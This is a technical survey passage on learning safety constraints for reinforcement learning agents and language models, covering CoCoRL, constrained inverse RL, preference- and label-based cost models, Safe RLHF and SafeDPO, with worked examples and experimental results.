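All the methods described so far require a known reward for each task. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does not. It uses the fact that limits in a CMDP apply to averages.

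Suppose one porter averages 0.8 close passes and 0.2 speeding incidents per trip, and another averages 0.2 and 0.8. A robot that copies each porter on half of its trips will average 0.5 of each. If the cost is any weighted sum of the two counts, the robot's average cost is halfway between the porters' average costs. So if both porters are within the limit, the robot is too, even though nobody has told it the limit or the porters' goals.

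CoCoRL extends this to any number of demonstrators and features:

1. Measure each demonstrator's average features, such as the rate of close passes.
2. Find the region that contains every mixture of these averages. Its flat sides are linear limits, so they can serve as cost functions with thresholds.
3. Use ordinary constrained RL to maximize the new task's reward within those limits.

By the safety theorem, every policy with average features inside the region satisfies the true constraints. This holds even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks, as long as they are safe. The theorem requires features that capture everything the true costs depend on. It also assumes exact averages, so with a finite number of recordings the agent may exceed a limit slightly.

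### The objection that this is only replay

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay earlier behavior, so it cannot generalize meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues' own experiments give this objection some support. In 10-by-10 grids with new goals, CoCoRL performed exactly as well as a baseline that chose the best demonstrated policy for the new reward.

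That result holds mathematically whenever the reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the costs. A mixture of behaviors then earns an average of their individual rewards, so it can't beat the best of them. In such cases, the learned constraint is no more useful than a list of what people have already done.

No larger region is guaranteed to be safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any policy outside the region, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. For example, a robot might average 0.8 close passes and 0.8 speeding incidents. If the true rule limits the sum of the two to 1, the robot breaks it with a total of 1.6, even though both porters obey it.

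Under the same theorem, the developer also can't approve a robot with no incidents of either kind, because the data don't rule out an implausible rule that requires some. If the developer assumes that more incidents never make a robot safer, any robot with no more incidents of each kind than some mixture is safe too. The reply is therefore mathematically correct, but only for a learner that assumes nothing more about the constraint. Kim and colleagues can go further than CoCoRL because they assume known rewards and a limited set of plausible constraints.

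*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates the demonstrators' rewards, whereas the other two approaches ignore them or take them as known.

### From turning to driving straight

The driving experiments are a better test of generalization. At a simulated intersection, artificial drivers turned left or right, each with somewhat different preferences about speed and steering. CoCoRL learned constraints from these turns and then had to drive straight on. The hidden constraints allowed speeding on 20% of steps, driving too close to another car on 20%, leaving the road on 10% and being in a collision on 5%. These limits are very loose, so "safe" here means only that the agent stayed within them.

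Every policy that CoCoRL found inside its region satisfied the true limits, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the region was sometimes so small that the optimizer found no policy in it. In those cases, the researchers used a controller that stops before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. Copying the best demonstrated policy did much worse on the new task, because none of the drivers had gone straight.

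Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Ray and colleagues' conjecture. CoCoRL's constraint and the IRL penalties were learned from demonstrations of the same driving, but only the constraint stayed reliable when the task changed.

However, the success depended on which features the constraint learner received. The simulator recorded nine, including the car's direction of travel, but the researchers used only four: speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. If direction of travel had been included, going straight would have been outside every mixture of left and right turns. The researchers say that the method also works with all nine features, given more demonstrations and more variety among them. The added demonstrations would have to include more than left and right turns.

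The engineers had already listed the events that might matter, and the demonstrations were used to learn how often each could acceptably happen. This is useful when people know the hazards but not the acceptable rates, though it does not help with a hazard that nobody has listed.

### Rewards learned under a known constraint

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the opposite problem in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which also bears on the conjecture. They assume that the constraint is known and ask when a learned reward will still work after the limits or the environment change.

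They give an example with two actions, which could be two routes through a hospital. Say the ward route's reward is 2 points higher than the other's, and a rule allows the ward route on at most 75% of trips. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would take it on 88% of trips without the rule and 75% with it. A learner that ignores the rule will infer from the 75% that the ward route's reward is only 1.1 points higher. If the hospital later lifts the rule, an agent using this learned reward will stay at 75%, while the demonstrator would go back to 88%.

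Knowing the rule helps, but the learner can conclude only that the advantage is at least 1.1 points, because any advantage that large or larger would push the demonstrator up to the limit.

Their main theorem applies to demonstrators who randomize in roughly this way. A learned reward gives the right behavior for every possible threshold and every small change to the transition probabilities only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations from one environment can't identify the true reward this precisely when there is more than one state and every reward function is a candidate. They can if the developer restricts the candidates so that neither shaping nor the safety cost could explain any difference between them.

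They tested this in a grid of 36 squares, where the agent could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two rectangles. After learning, they removed both limits and compared how the agent and the expert divided their time among states and actions. On a scale where 0 is identical and 2 is completely different, the results were:

| Candidate rewards | Learner knows the limits | Learner ignores the limits |
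|---|---|---|
| On the 20 boundary squares only | 0.0000001 | 0.24 |
| On all 36 squares | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Separating the reward from the constraint therefore made the reward easier to reuse, as Ray and colleagues hoped. But the constraint was given rather than learned, and only its threshold changed, so the experiment does not show that a learned constraint works with a new reward.

### Which demonstrations help most

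Demonstrations of additional tasks can quickly narrow the possible constraints. In a small grid used by Chou and colleagues, 11,648 sets of forbidden squares were consistent with the first demonstration. Adding a second, with a different start and goal, reduced this to 48, a third to 12 and a fourth to 3.

Their theorem shows that only an outer shell of the forbidden area is learnable. A complete shell would be enough for new tasks, because a robot that starts outside could not step over it, but demonstrations often leave gaps. If people take the shortest safe path, squares beside a long straight wall can remain uncertain, because every shortcut through one of them also passes through others. A robot doing a new task could then go through such a gap.

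Requesting the right demonstrations can close some gaps in a learned constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) fits a statistical model that estimates the constraint at each point and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method looks for a point that is probably on the edge of the forbidden area but where the model is very uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch that point, requests a demonstration, and refits the model.

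With a simulated wheeled robot and the hardest of three obstacle shapes, the model misclassified 0.4% of test points, compared with 5.1% when starts and goals were random. With a simulated quadcopter, the error rate was 0.8%, compared with 5.8% for random starts and goals. With a real seven-joint robot arm, the method also mapped an obstacle more accurately than random sampling did.

Outside a simulator, someone would have to check the requests, because the settings accepted some starting points whose estimated probability of being safe was as low as 30%. Qiu and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the map. An error of 0.8% could be harmless, or it could fall where the next task leads.

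### What the tests changed

Researchers use "transfer" and "generalization" for several different changes. The table shows what each experiment varied between learning and testing.

| Experiment | Learned from | Tested on | New task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, maze | Ten goals | The same ten goals | No |
| Lindner and colleagues, grids | One set of goals | New goals in the same grid | Yes |
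| Lindner and colleagues, driving | Left and right turns | Going straight | Yes |
| Lindner and colleagues, driving | Traffic with defensive drivers | Traffic with aggressive drivers | No |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, grid | Two limits in force | The same goals without limits | No |
| CF-KKT, mazes | Safe routes in four mazes | 20 starting points in each of the same mazes | No |

The last row comes from *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), in which a separate planner used the learned map of forbidden areas to find a route to the goal. The robot spent 4% to 9% of its time in truly forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE, which learns from unsafe recordings as well as safe ones. Even with the true map, this reached 6% in one maze because the robot cut corners. The results show that a separate planner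 can use a constraint learned from safe data alone, but the constraint was tested only in the mazes where it was learned.

Some other experiments also did not test a learned constraint in a new task. Yue and colleagues altered the grids, but the agent still had to reach the goal. Vishwakarma and colleagues used new layouts, but the robot still had to navigate past obstacles.

Evidence about new tasks comes mainly from CoCoRL, which was tested in small grids and one driving simulator. In the grids, the method did no better than choosing among existing policies, and in the simulator, people had selected the relevant features. Constraints represented by neural networks are the ones that might capture requirements nobody can write down, but none of these experiments tests the conjecture for such constraints on a task absent from the training data.

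Such a test would be easy to run in Kim and colleagues' maze. Researchers could hold back one goal at a time, learn a shared cost function from the other nine, and count how often an agent walks through walls while heading for the tenth. They could then repeat the test with a penalty learned from the same demonstrations. If the agent with the constraint crossed fewer walls and reached the goal as often, the conjecture would hold in that maze. If it failed to reach the goal because the cost function treated open squares as walls, nine tasks would have been too few to distinguish forbidden squares from unvisited ones.

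## Learning constraints from comparisons and safety labels

People can judge an agent's own runs by saying which of two was safer or whether one was acceptable. Because the agent tries many things, some of them unsafe, these judgments can distinguish forbidden squares from unvisited ones, which safe demonstrations often can't.

A cost model is trained on comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, except that the run with the lower total cost is more likely to be preferred.

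### The missing zero point

Suppose one cost model gives three robot behaviors costs of 2, 0.5 and −1, and another gives them 7, 5.5 and 4. The differences between the behaviors' costs are the same in both models, so both fit any set of comparisons equally well. With a threshold of 0, however, the first model allows one behavior and the second allows none.

Comparisons alone therefore can't supply the zero point that a limit needs, but safe/unsafe labels can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run that lies exactly on the threshold and has a learned cost of 0:

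P(A labeled safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(A)))

Here C(A) is the total of the learned costs along run A. The first model predicts that people will label the three behaviors safe 12%, 38% and 73% of the time. The second predicts less than 2% for each. If people usually call the third behavior safe, the first model fits the labels far better.

A developer could also use a real run as the reference. If the hospital declares the middle behavior just acceptable, the threshold is 0.5 in the first model and 5.5 in the second, and both models allow the same two behaviors. The developer could instead state the limit as a count, such as 40 unsafe steps per run. People would then have to label the unsafe steps, since comparing two runs doesn't show how many each contains.

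### Correct labels, wrong average

A cost model can rank and label every run correctly and still give the wrong answer about whether a policy meets the constraint, because a CMDP limits the average cost. Suppose the limit is 20, and a policy produces nine runs with a true cost of 15 and one with a true cost of 95. The average is 23, which exceeds the limit. A cost model with a limit of 0 that assigns −1 to each of the nine runs and 3 to the tenth ranks and labels them all correctly. But its average is −0.6, so the policy appears to meet the constraint.

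Plain Bradley-Terry training does little to correct this. Once the model rates the bad run's cost 4 points above the others, it already predicts the comparisons with 98% confidence, and widening the gap to 80 would hardly reduce the loss. The 2026 paper argues that true safety costs often have a heavy tail, because one collision can leave a robot in a position where more will follow. The learned costs are distributed more symmetrically, so they understate the average cost.

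The proposed remedy, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" above the threshold. For runs labeled unsafe, the label loss replaces C with C − δ, where δ is positive. With δ = 1, an unsafe run that scores 3 has a loss of 0.13 instead of 0.05, so training pushes its score up harder. The researchers prove that, under the label loss, the dead zone raises the learned cost of every unsafe run, but they do not prove that the increase is the right size.

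Training goes as follows:

1. Fit the cost model to comparisons and safety labels on recorded runs.
2. Train the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, keeping the average learned cost at or below 0.
3. From time to time, collect labels on a small batch of the agent's new runs.
4. Adjust δ, refit the cost model and return to step 2.

The adjustment in step 4 compares the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe with the share that the labelers mark as unsafe. If the model's share is too low, the method should become stricter. This check would not catch the error in the ten-run example, because both shares are 10%.

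The loss also includes a term that favors varied scores from the cost model, because nearly equal scores give the policy little information about how to improve. Without this term, the agent's reward on one navigation task was 20.7 instead of 23.4, at almost the same cost.

The main experiments used six tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. A script with access to the hidden cost answered up to 20,000 questions for each method. The table shows the reward, then the true cost, on the three navigation tasks.

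| Task (limit) | Agent given the true cost | Plain Bradley-Terry | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5, 20.7 | 24.3, 27.0 | 23.4, 18.5 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, 36.2 | 4.1, 41.9 | 3.2, 34.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0, 38.3 | 9.0, 50.8 | 8.7, 37.5 |

The plain Bradley-Terry agent exceeded the limit on all three tasks. On Goal, its average learned cost was 0.12, almost at its own threshold of 0, but its true cost was 35% over the limit. The problem did not show up in classification accuracy. On Button, the plain model classified 82% of runs correctly and PbCRL's model classified 80%, yet only PbCRL's agent met the limit. The plain model came closer to the limit on the three walking and running tasks, where its costs were between 4.9 and 5.9 against a limit of 5.

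The size of the dead zone strongly affects the true cost. On Goal, initial values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 2 led to true costs of 28.1, 27.5, 18.5 and 16.5, respectively. The researchers could see that 1 was a good choice because they had the true cost and the true limit, which a hospital would not have.

PbCRL also relied on data that a real project would lack. It used 18,000 of its questions on recorded runs from an agent trained with the true cost, and only 2,000 on the new agent's behavior. Without those last 2,000, the true cost on Goal rose to 22.7.

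They also made some of the answers wrong and measured how far the learned costs were from the true distribution. The distance rose from 16.8 with no errors to 36.8 with 10% errors and 82.8 with 30%. At 30%, PbCRL's costs fitted slightly worse than the plain model's. The test measured only the fit of the costs, not how the errors would affect the agents' safety.

### Blaming single steps for a bad run

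A label on a whole run is quick to give, but constrained RL needs a cost for each step. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn costs of 0 or 1 and have the developer set the threshold. An evaluator watches a run and marks each segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be a single step or the entire run.

The obvious model, which multiplies the steps' probabilities of being safe to get the segment's, works badly for long segments. If each of 500 steps has a 90% chance of being safe, the product is about 10⁻²³, and training becomes unstable.

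Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is:

P(step is safe) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

A step gets a cost of 1 if the estimated share of safe runs among those containing it is below ½. Suppose the hospital robot crosses the lobby in 300 safe runs and 100 unsafe ones. The estimate is 75%, so crossing the lobby gets a cost of 0. Brushing past a bed makes any run unsafe, so its estimate is 0% and it gets a cost of 1. Approaching the ward door is harmless, but the robot usually goes on to brush past a bed. If the approach appears in 40 safe runs and 60 unsafe ones, its estimate is 40% and it wrongly gets a cost of 1.

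If the labels are correct and cover every step, the learned cost can overestimate the true cost but never underestimate it, so an agent that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. This guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator overlooks a danger or the network must estimate the cost of steps that nobody labeled.

An overly cautious model can also stay that way. A robot that avoids the ward door collects no safe runs past it, so it gets no data to correct the error. If the model instead underestimates the cost of passing the door, the robot goes past it and the evaluator can object.

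To reduce the number of labels needed, the method shows the evaluator only those runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, it used about 1,950 queries and did better than methods that chose 2,000 runs at random or by the model's uncertainty.

The evaluator in these experiments was a script, and the number of labels it had to give still varied greatly between tasks. About 890 labels on whole runs were enough for a task in which a robot circles inside two boundaries. On the Goal task, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that the researchers used labels on single steps. The script labeled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps. A person giving one label per second would need about 2,200 hours to do the same.

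With step labels, the agent on Goal earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, within its limit of 40. The best run of an agent given the true cost earned 26.2. In the PbCRL experiments, where the same method received only coarser labels, it earned 5.8 on a Goal task with a limit of 20. Its true cost was 8.2, but its cost model estimated 89.5. The model had probably assigned cost to many harmless steps, as in the ward-door example.

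The learned cost also worked for another robot on the same task. The researchers trained a cost model with the simple Point robot, leaving out readings of the robot's own motion, and used it to train the four-legged Doggo. On Goal, Doggo earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it was trained with the true cost.

### When the threshold is unknown too

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that nobody can state the costs, the thresholds or even the number of constraints. The labeler says only whether a run was acceptable, meaning it met every requirement.

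Low and Kumar's simpler model learns a cost for each step and a single threshold, and predicts a run's label from the difference between the threshold and the run's total cost. Adding the same number to the threshold and the total leaves this difference unchanged, so the predictions and the constraint stay the same. However, Low and Kumar argue that having so many equivalent solutions makes accurate estimates harder. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent trained with this model had an average cost of 284 when the true limit was 25.

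Their main method, TraCeS, has no separate threshold to learn. It estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable after each step, and blames a step for any drop:

score of step t = P(acceptable through step t) / P(acceptable through step t − 1)

Suppose the probability is 98% after the first step, 98% after the second and 49% after the third. The scores are 0.98, 1 and 0.5, and their product is the final 49%. Taking negative logarithms turns them into costs of 0.02, 0 and 0.69, which add up like ordinary costs. The agent must keep the average total at or below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. If it does, and the estimates are right, at least 90% of its runs are acceptable.

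In this method, the same action can have different costs at different times. A close pass matters little early in a run but a lot when the robot has almost used up its allowance. The cost model therefore keeps a summary of the run so far, and the policy receives that summary as part of its state. In the tests, the learned cost usually peaked around when the hidden total reached the limit. The method assumes that later good behavior can't make up for an earlier violation.

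The developer still has to choose the 90%. The constraint therefore differs from the one given to the comparison agent, which knew the true cost and only had to keep its average at or below 25. TraCeS met that average limit on all 12 tasks, but its returns were mostly somewhat lower than the comparison agent's. Each task had a single hidden cost, so these results do not show how well one label per run can represent several requirements.

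### Ranked groups of demonstrations

People can sort runs into a few groups instead of comparing them in pairs. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use groups such as good, bad and very bad, and treat every pair of runs from different groups as a comparison. Sorting 180 runs into three groups of 60 gives 10,800 comparisons.

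The method assumes that the task reward is known. For each feature of the environment, it infers whether the feature is a constraint and how large a penalty it carries. It repeatedly proposes a small change, which is to switch a constraint on or off or to alter a penalty. It always accepts a change that makes the rankings more probable, and it sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable so that it explores many explanations. Unlike most methods for inferring constraints from demonstrations, it does not have to train a new policy for each proposal.

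Rankings don't show how much worse one group is than another. The order "good, scrape, hit" doesn't show that hitting a patient is far worse than scraping a wall. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin from the better run's score before applying the Bradley-Terry formula, so the learned scores have to be further apart to fit the ranking. If the expert says, for example, that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad, the researchers choose margins that reproduce this ratio.

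In a simple navigation task with penalties of 10 and 100, the method identified both constrained features, and the margins brought its penalty estimates closer to the true values. It also estimated the position of a forbidden boundary for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Its mean squared errors were 0.07 and 0.20, respectively, compared with 69.7 and 103.4 for Gaurav and colleagues' method for soft constraints. It took less than an hour per robot, while the older method took about six hours. However, it used 100 runs ranked as bad, which the older method did not have.

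The method returns penalties but doesn't set a limit on how many violations are allowed. The known reward gives the penalties a scale, which is enough when any violation is unacceptable. A hospital that tolerates a few close passes would still have to specify the number it allows.

### Crowds with different goals

People often judge safety and success together when they compare behaviors. One nurse may prefer a fast robot and another a quiet one, while both reject a robot that hits patients. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to recover the shared safety requirement from such comparisons and use it in a new task.

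One approach is to model each person's reward as a personal part minus a shared penalty K for each unsafe step. If K is large enough, everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will also rank safe runs above unsafe ones. For runs of 100 steps with personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, K must exceed 200.

But the model also learns the personal parts. It ranks runs by how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. Lin and Brown prove that if one type of person supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model's ranking matches theirs exactly. The share that guarantees this is always more than half and can be nearly all, depending on how far apart the disputed runs are in that group's ranking. If most of the nurses prefer slow robots, an agent trained on the learned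 reward may move slowly even when its new task is urgent.

Their method infers the different types of rater from sets of comparisons and trains a policy to satisfy each type. A higher-level policy then chooses among these policies at every step to maximize the new task's reward, without adding the learned reward to it. The higher-level policy receives no safety signal, but the combination is safe if all the policies it can choose from are safe.

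This works for constraints that ban something outright, but not for constraints that limit a total. Suppose the limit is one close pass per day, and one policy makes its pass in the morning while another makes its pass in the afternoon. Switching from the first policy to the second at noon results in two close passes, which exceeds the limit.

In six simulated tasks, two versions of the method earned 92% and 93% of the reward of an agent with access to the true safety signal. They incurred 2% and 3% of the cost of an agent that ignored safety. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weights gave 82% of the reward and 5% of the cost. When one type of rater supplied ten times as much data as the others, the method's average reward hardly changed.

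An agent trained on comparisons about safety alone did even better, with 104% of the reward and 1% of the cost. This supports asking people about safety separately when possible, as Ray and colleagues' split between "do" and "don't" would suggest. However, that agent added the learned safety score to its reward instead of using it as a limit.

### Whose requirement the model learns

Lin and Brown assume that everyone agrees on which steps are unsafe. They also consider people who agree on the costs but tolerate different totals, and define the shared requirement as the most permissive of their limits. If three nurses would accept at most 2, 5 and 10 close passes per day, all three would object to 11, so the shared limit is 10, even though two of them would reject a robot that makes 10.

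A model trained on pooled safety labels follows the majority of those labels. If seven of ten nurses call a run safe, the formula for labels gives the run a cost of about −0.85, which is below 0, so the model treats it as safe. Each label counts equally, so a nurse who labels ten times as many runs as another has ten times the influence.

The developer could require broader agreement by lowering the threshold from 0 to about −2.9, which would accept a run only if at least 95% of its labels would be "safe." Requiring everyone's agreement would protect the most cautious person, but a single careless label could then rule out harmless behavior. None of these rules is correct for every hospital, and the people affected by the robot may not be the ones labeling its runs.

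Disagreement between labelers also differs from labeling error. If the same nurse gives different answers when shown the same run twice, the labels are noisy, and collecting more will help. If each nurse is consistent but the nurses differ from one another, more labels will only measure the split more precisely. Developers can distinguish the two cases by repeating some questions and recording who answered. When nurses consistently disagree, someone has to decide which rule to apply, and developers who pool the labels make that decision without noticing.

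### Tests on Safety Gym's successor

Four of the five studies above used tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to the benchmark that Ray and colleagues recommended for this purpose. Papadimitriou and Brown used other simulations. The table compares agents with learned costs to agents that received the true cost or safety signal. The last row also includes tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a similar benchmark.

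| Study | Tasks | Reward, relative to the agent given the true cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | 9 | 45% to 94% | Violations on at most 1.9% of steps, or cost at most 3% above the limit |
| Low and Kumar | 8 | 79% to 99% on seven tasks, 154% on Hopper | Within the limit on all eight |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* | 6 | 67% to nearly 100% | Within the limit on all six |
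| Lin and Brown | 6 | 92% to 93% on average | 2% to 3% of the cost of ignoring safety |

The rows are not directly comparable. Chirra and colleagues compared their agent's average performance with the best single run of the agent with the true cost, which makes their percentages look worse. In Low and Kumar's tests, the agent with the true cost exceeded the limit on three of the eight tasks, including Hopper.

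Together, the results show that a learned cost can nearly replace the true one when the answers are plentiful and consistent. They address only part of the 2019 question, because scripts generated all the answers in these tasks from known formulas.

A test with people need not take much work. On the circling task, Chirra and colleagues used about 890 labels on whole runs. If a person needs ten seconds to watch and judge a sped-up run, that many labels would take about two and a half hours. Researchers could train one agent on people's labels and another on the script's, then compare the agents' true costs. They could repeat the test with a requirement that has no formula, such as not startling a pedestrian, and ask a second group of people to judge the trained agent.

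## Constrained preference training of language models

Most of the robot experiments with learned costs used scripts in place of people. With language models, researchers have trained cost models on large numbers of human judgments. In the best-known method, Safe RLHF, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University combined RLHF with a limit on a learned cost. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so.

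In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which answer is better overall. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better than a refusal, but the refusal is safer. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide how much each quality counts, and annotators may disagree about this. In Safe RLHF, they judge separately which answer follows the instruction better and which is safer.

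### How Safe RLHF works

The method has four steps:

1. Annotators label each answer harmful or harmless. They then rank the answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels.
4. PPO trains the language model to maximize the reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

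The reward model uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss:

reward loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where σ is the logistic function. For a pair in which answer u is more harmful than answer v, the cost model's loss has two further terms:

cost loss = −log σ(C(u) − C(v)) − log σ(s(u) × C(u)) − log σ(s(v) × C(v))

Here s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the less harmful one. The other two terms push the costs of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below 0, a zero point that comparisons alone don't set. If the model gives a harmful answer a cost of 2 and a harmless refusal a cost of −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49.

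The rankings matter as well as the labels. When Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, training improved harmlessness much less, probably because a label puts a mild insult and bomb-making instructions in the same class, while a ranking shows which is worse.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, a 2025 paper, adds a statistical guarantee that the average meets the limit.) PPO then maximizes the following score, minus the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model:

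(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight. With λ = 3, the cost has three quarters of the weight. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the total weight constant, so the KL penalty matters equally at every λ. The multiplier changes as follows:

log(new λ) = log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α is the step size, and the average comes from the model's recent answers. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. If recent answers have an average cost of −1, they exceed the limit by 2, so log λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average is −4, λ falls to 0.96.

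Unlike Safety Gym's count of unsafe steps, Safe RLHF's cost is a score with no fixed range, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If 80% of answers are safe with a cost of −5 and 20% are harmful with a cost of 5, the average cost is −3.

### The 2023 experiments

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's LLaMA and fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They ran three rounds of Safe RLHF and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current model wrote three to six different answers to each prompt, which gave 3 to 15 pairs to compare. PKU-Beaver's project website, *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, offers a dataset of up to a million labeled pairs.

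Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set. For example, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that used a person's race to decide whether they were a good government official, but Beaver-v3 refused the same request.

Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Many of these prompts were written to be risky. When human raters compared the models' answers directly, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, also used in chess, raters would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

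The cost models ranked 74% to 76% of held-out pairs as the annotators had, which is close to the likely limit. Annotators agreed with one another on only 66.5% of safety comparisons. If they made independent errors at the same rate, each would choose the right answer about 79% of the time, and no model could match their choices much more often than that. The cost models' accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones fell from 96% in the first round to about 85% in the later two, perhaps because the added prompts were harder.

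### Separate or combined judgments

Ray and colleagues conjectured that separating "do" from "don't" would make safety requirements easier to learn. To test the separation, Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the first round's answers again, this time giving a single overall preference. They then trained a model on those preferences with ordinary RLHF.

Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on overall preference. Guessing between two answers gives 50% agreement, so asking about helpfulness and safety separately produced noticeably more consistent data. In checks of 10% of the data, annotators and researchers agreed on at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

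The model trained on overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) repeated the comparison with three generations of Alpaca models, and training on separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness again led to better results on both.

In both experiments, the models trained with separate judgments also had a limit on cost. Separate judgments give the learner more information about each pair, so comparing the trained models doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the constraint. The agreement rates are still good evidence that people find the separate questions easier to answer consistently.

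### An adaptive constraint or a fixed weight

Another comparison better isolates the effect of the constraint. Dai and colleagues kept the separate reward and cost models but trained on R − νC, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF on both, according to GPT-4's judgments.

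This is close to a direct test of the conjecture that a limit works better than a penalty, and the result favors the limit. But in theory, a suitable fixed weight should do equally well. The KL penalty gives each weight a unique optimal policy, so the ties in the earlier two-action example do not arise. With the right weight and the same KL penalty, that policy is also the best one within the limit.

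The advantage in the experiment must therefore have another source. The experiment may not have tested the best fixed weight, or changing the weight during training may have helped. The fixed-weight formula also does not divide by 1 + λ, so a weight of 100 makes the KL penalty almost irrelevant. The adaptive multiplier has a clearer practical benefit, because it can find a suitable weight in one training run instead of seven.

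### SafeDPO

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model, and the language model must generate new answers throughout PPO training. Later methods try to achieve the same goal with less computation. Many build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO starts from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF:

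π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, raises or lowers it according to the reward, and rescales by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × log(π / π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model in the Bradley-Terry loss:

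DPO loss = −log σ(β × log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − β × log(π(worse) / π₀(worse)))

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) proposed an early constrained version of DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They still trained reward and cost models, used them to generate new comparisons based on r − λc, and ran DPO on those comparisons.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, eliminated both of those models. They returned to the strict constraint that no answer may be harmful, which amounts to giving every harmful answer a reward of minus infinity. The formula for the ideal model then gives harmful answers a probability of zero. It also means that any harmless answer beats any harmful one, so the constraint can be built into the data by editing the helpfulness comparisons:

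- If the preferred answer is harmless, keep the pair.
- If the preferred answer is harmful and the other is harmless, swap them.
- If both are harmful, discard the pair.

Ideally, ordinary DPO on the edited data then produces the solution under the strict constraint, but a real network trained on limited data only approximates it. The model also learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled answers were all harmful.

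SafeDPO can also push harmless and harmful answers further apart by subtracting a margin inside the loss. Its developers proved that the margin does not change the ideal solution, although *BSO* (2026) points out that it is a heuristic not derived from the constrained problem. In practice, safety was high at every margin from 0 to 20, but a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

SafeDPO's developers, then at LG AI Research, trained models on about 27,000 comparisons from Safe RLHF's dataset. The Beaver cost model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's answers as harmless, and GPT-4 classified all of them as harmless. The method worked about equally well on models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters.

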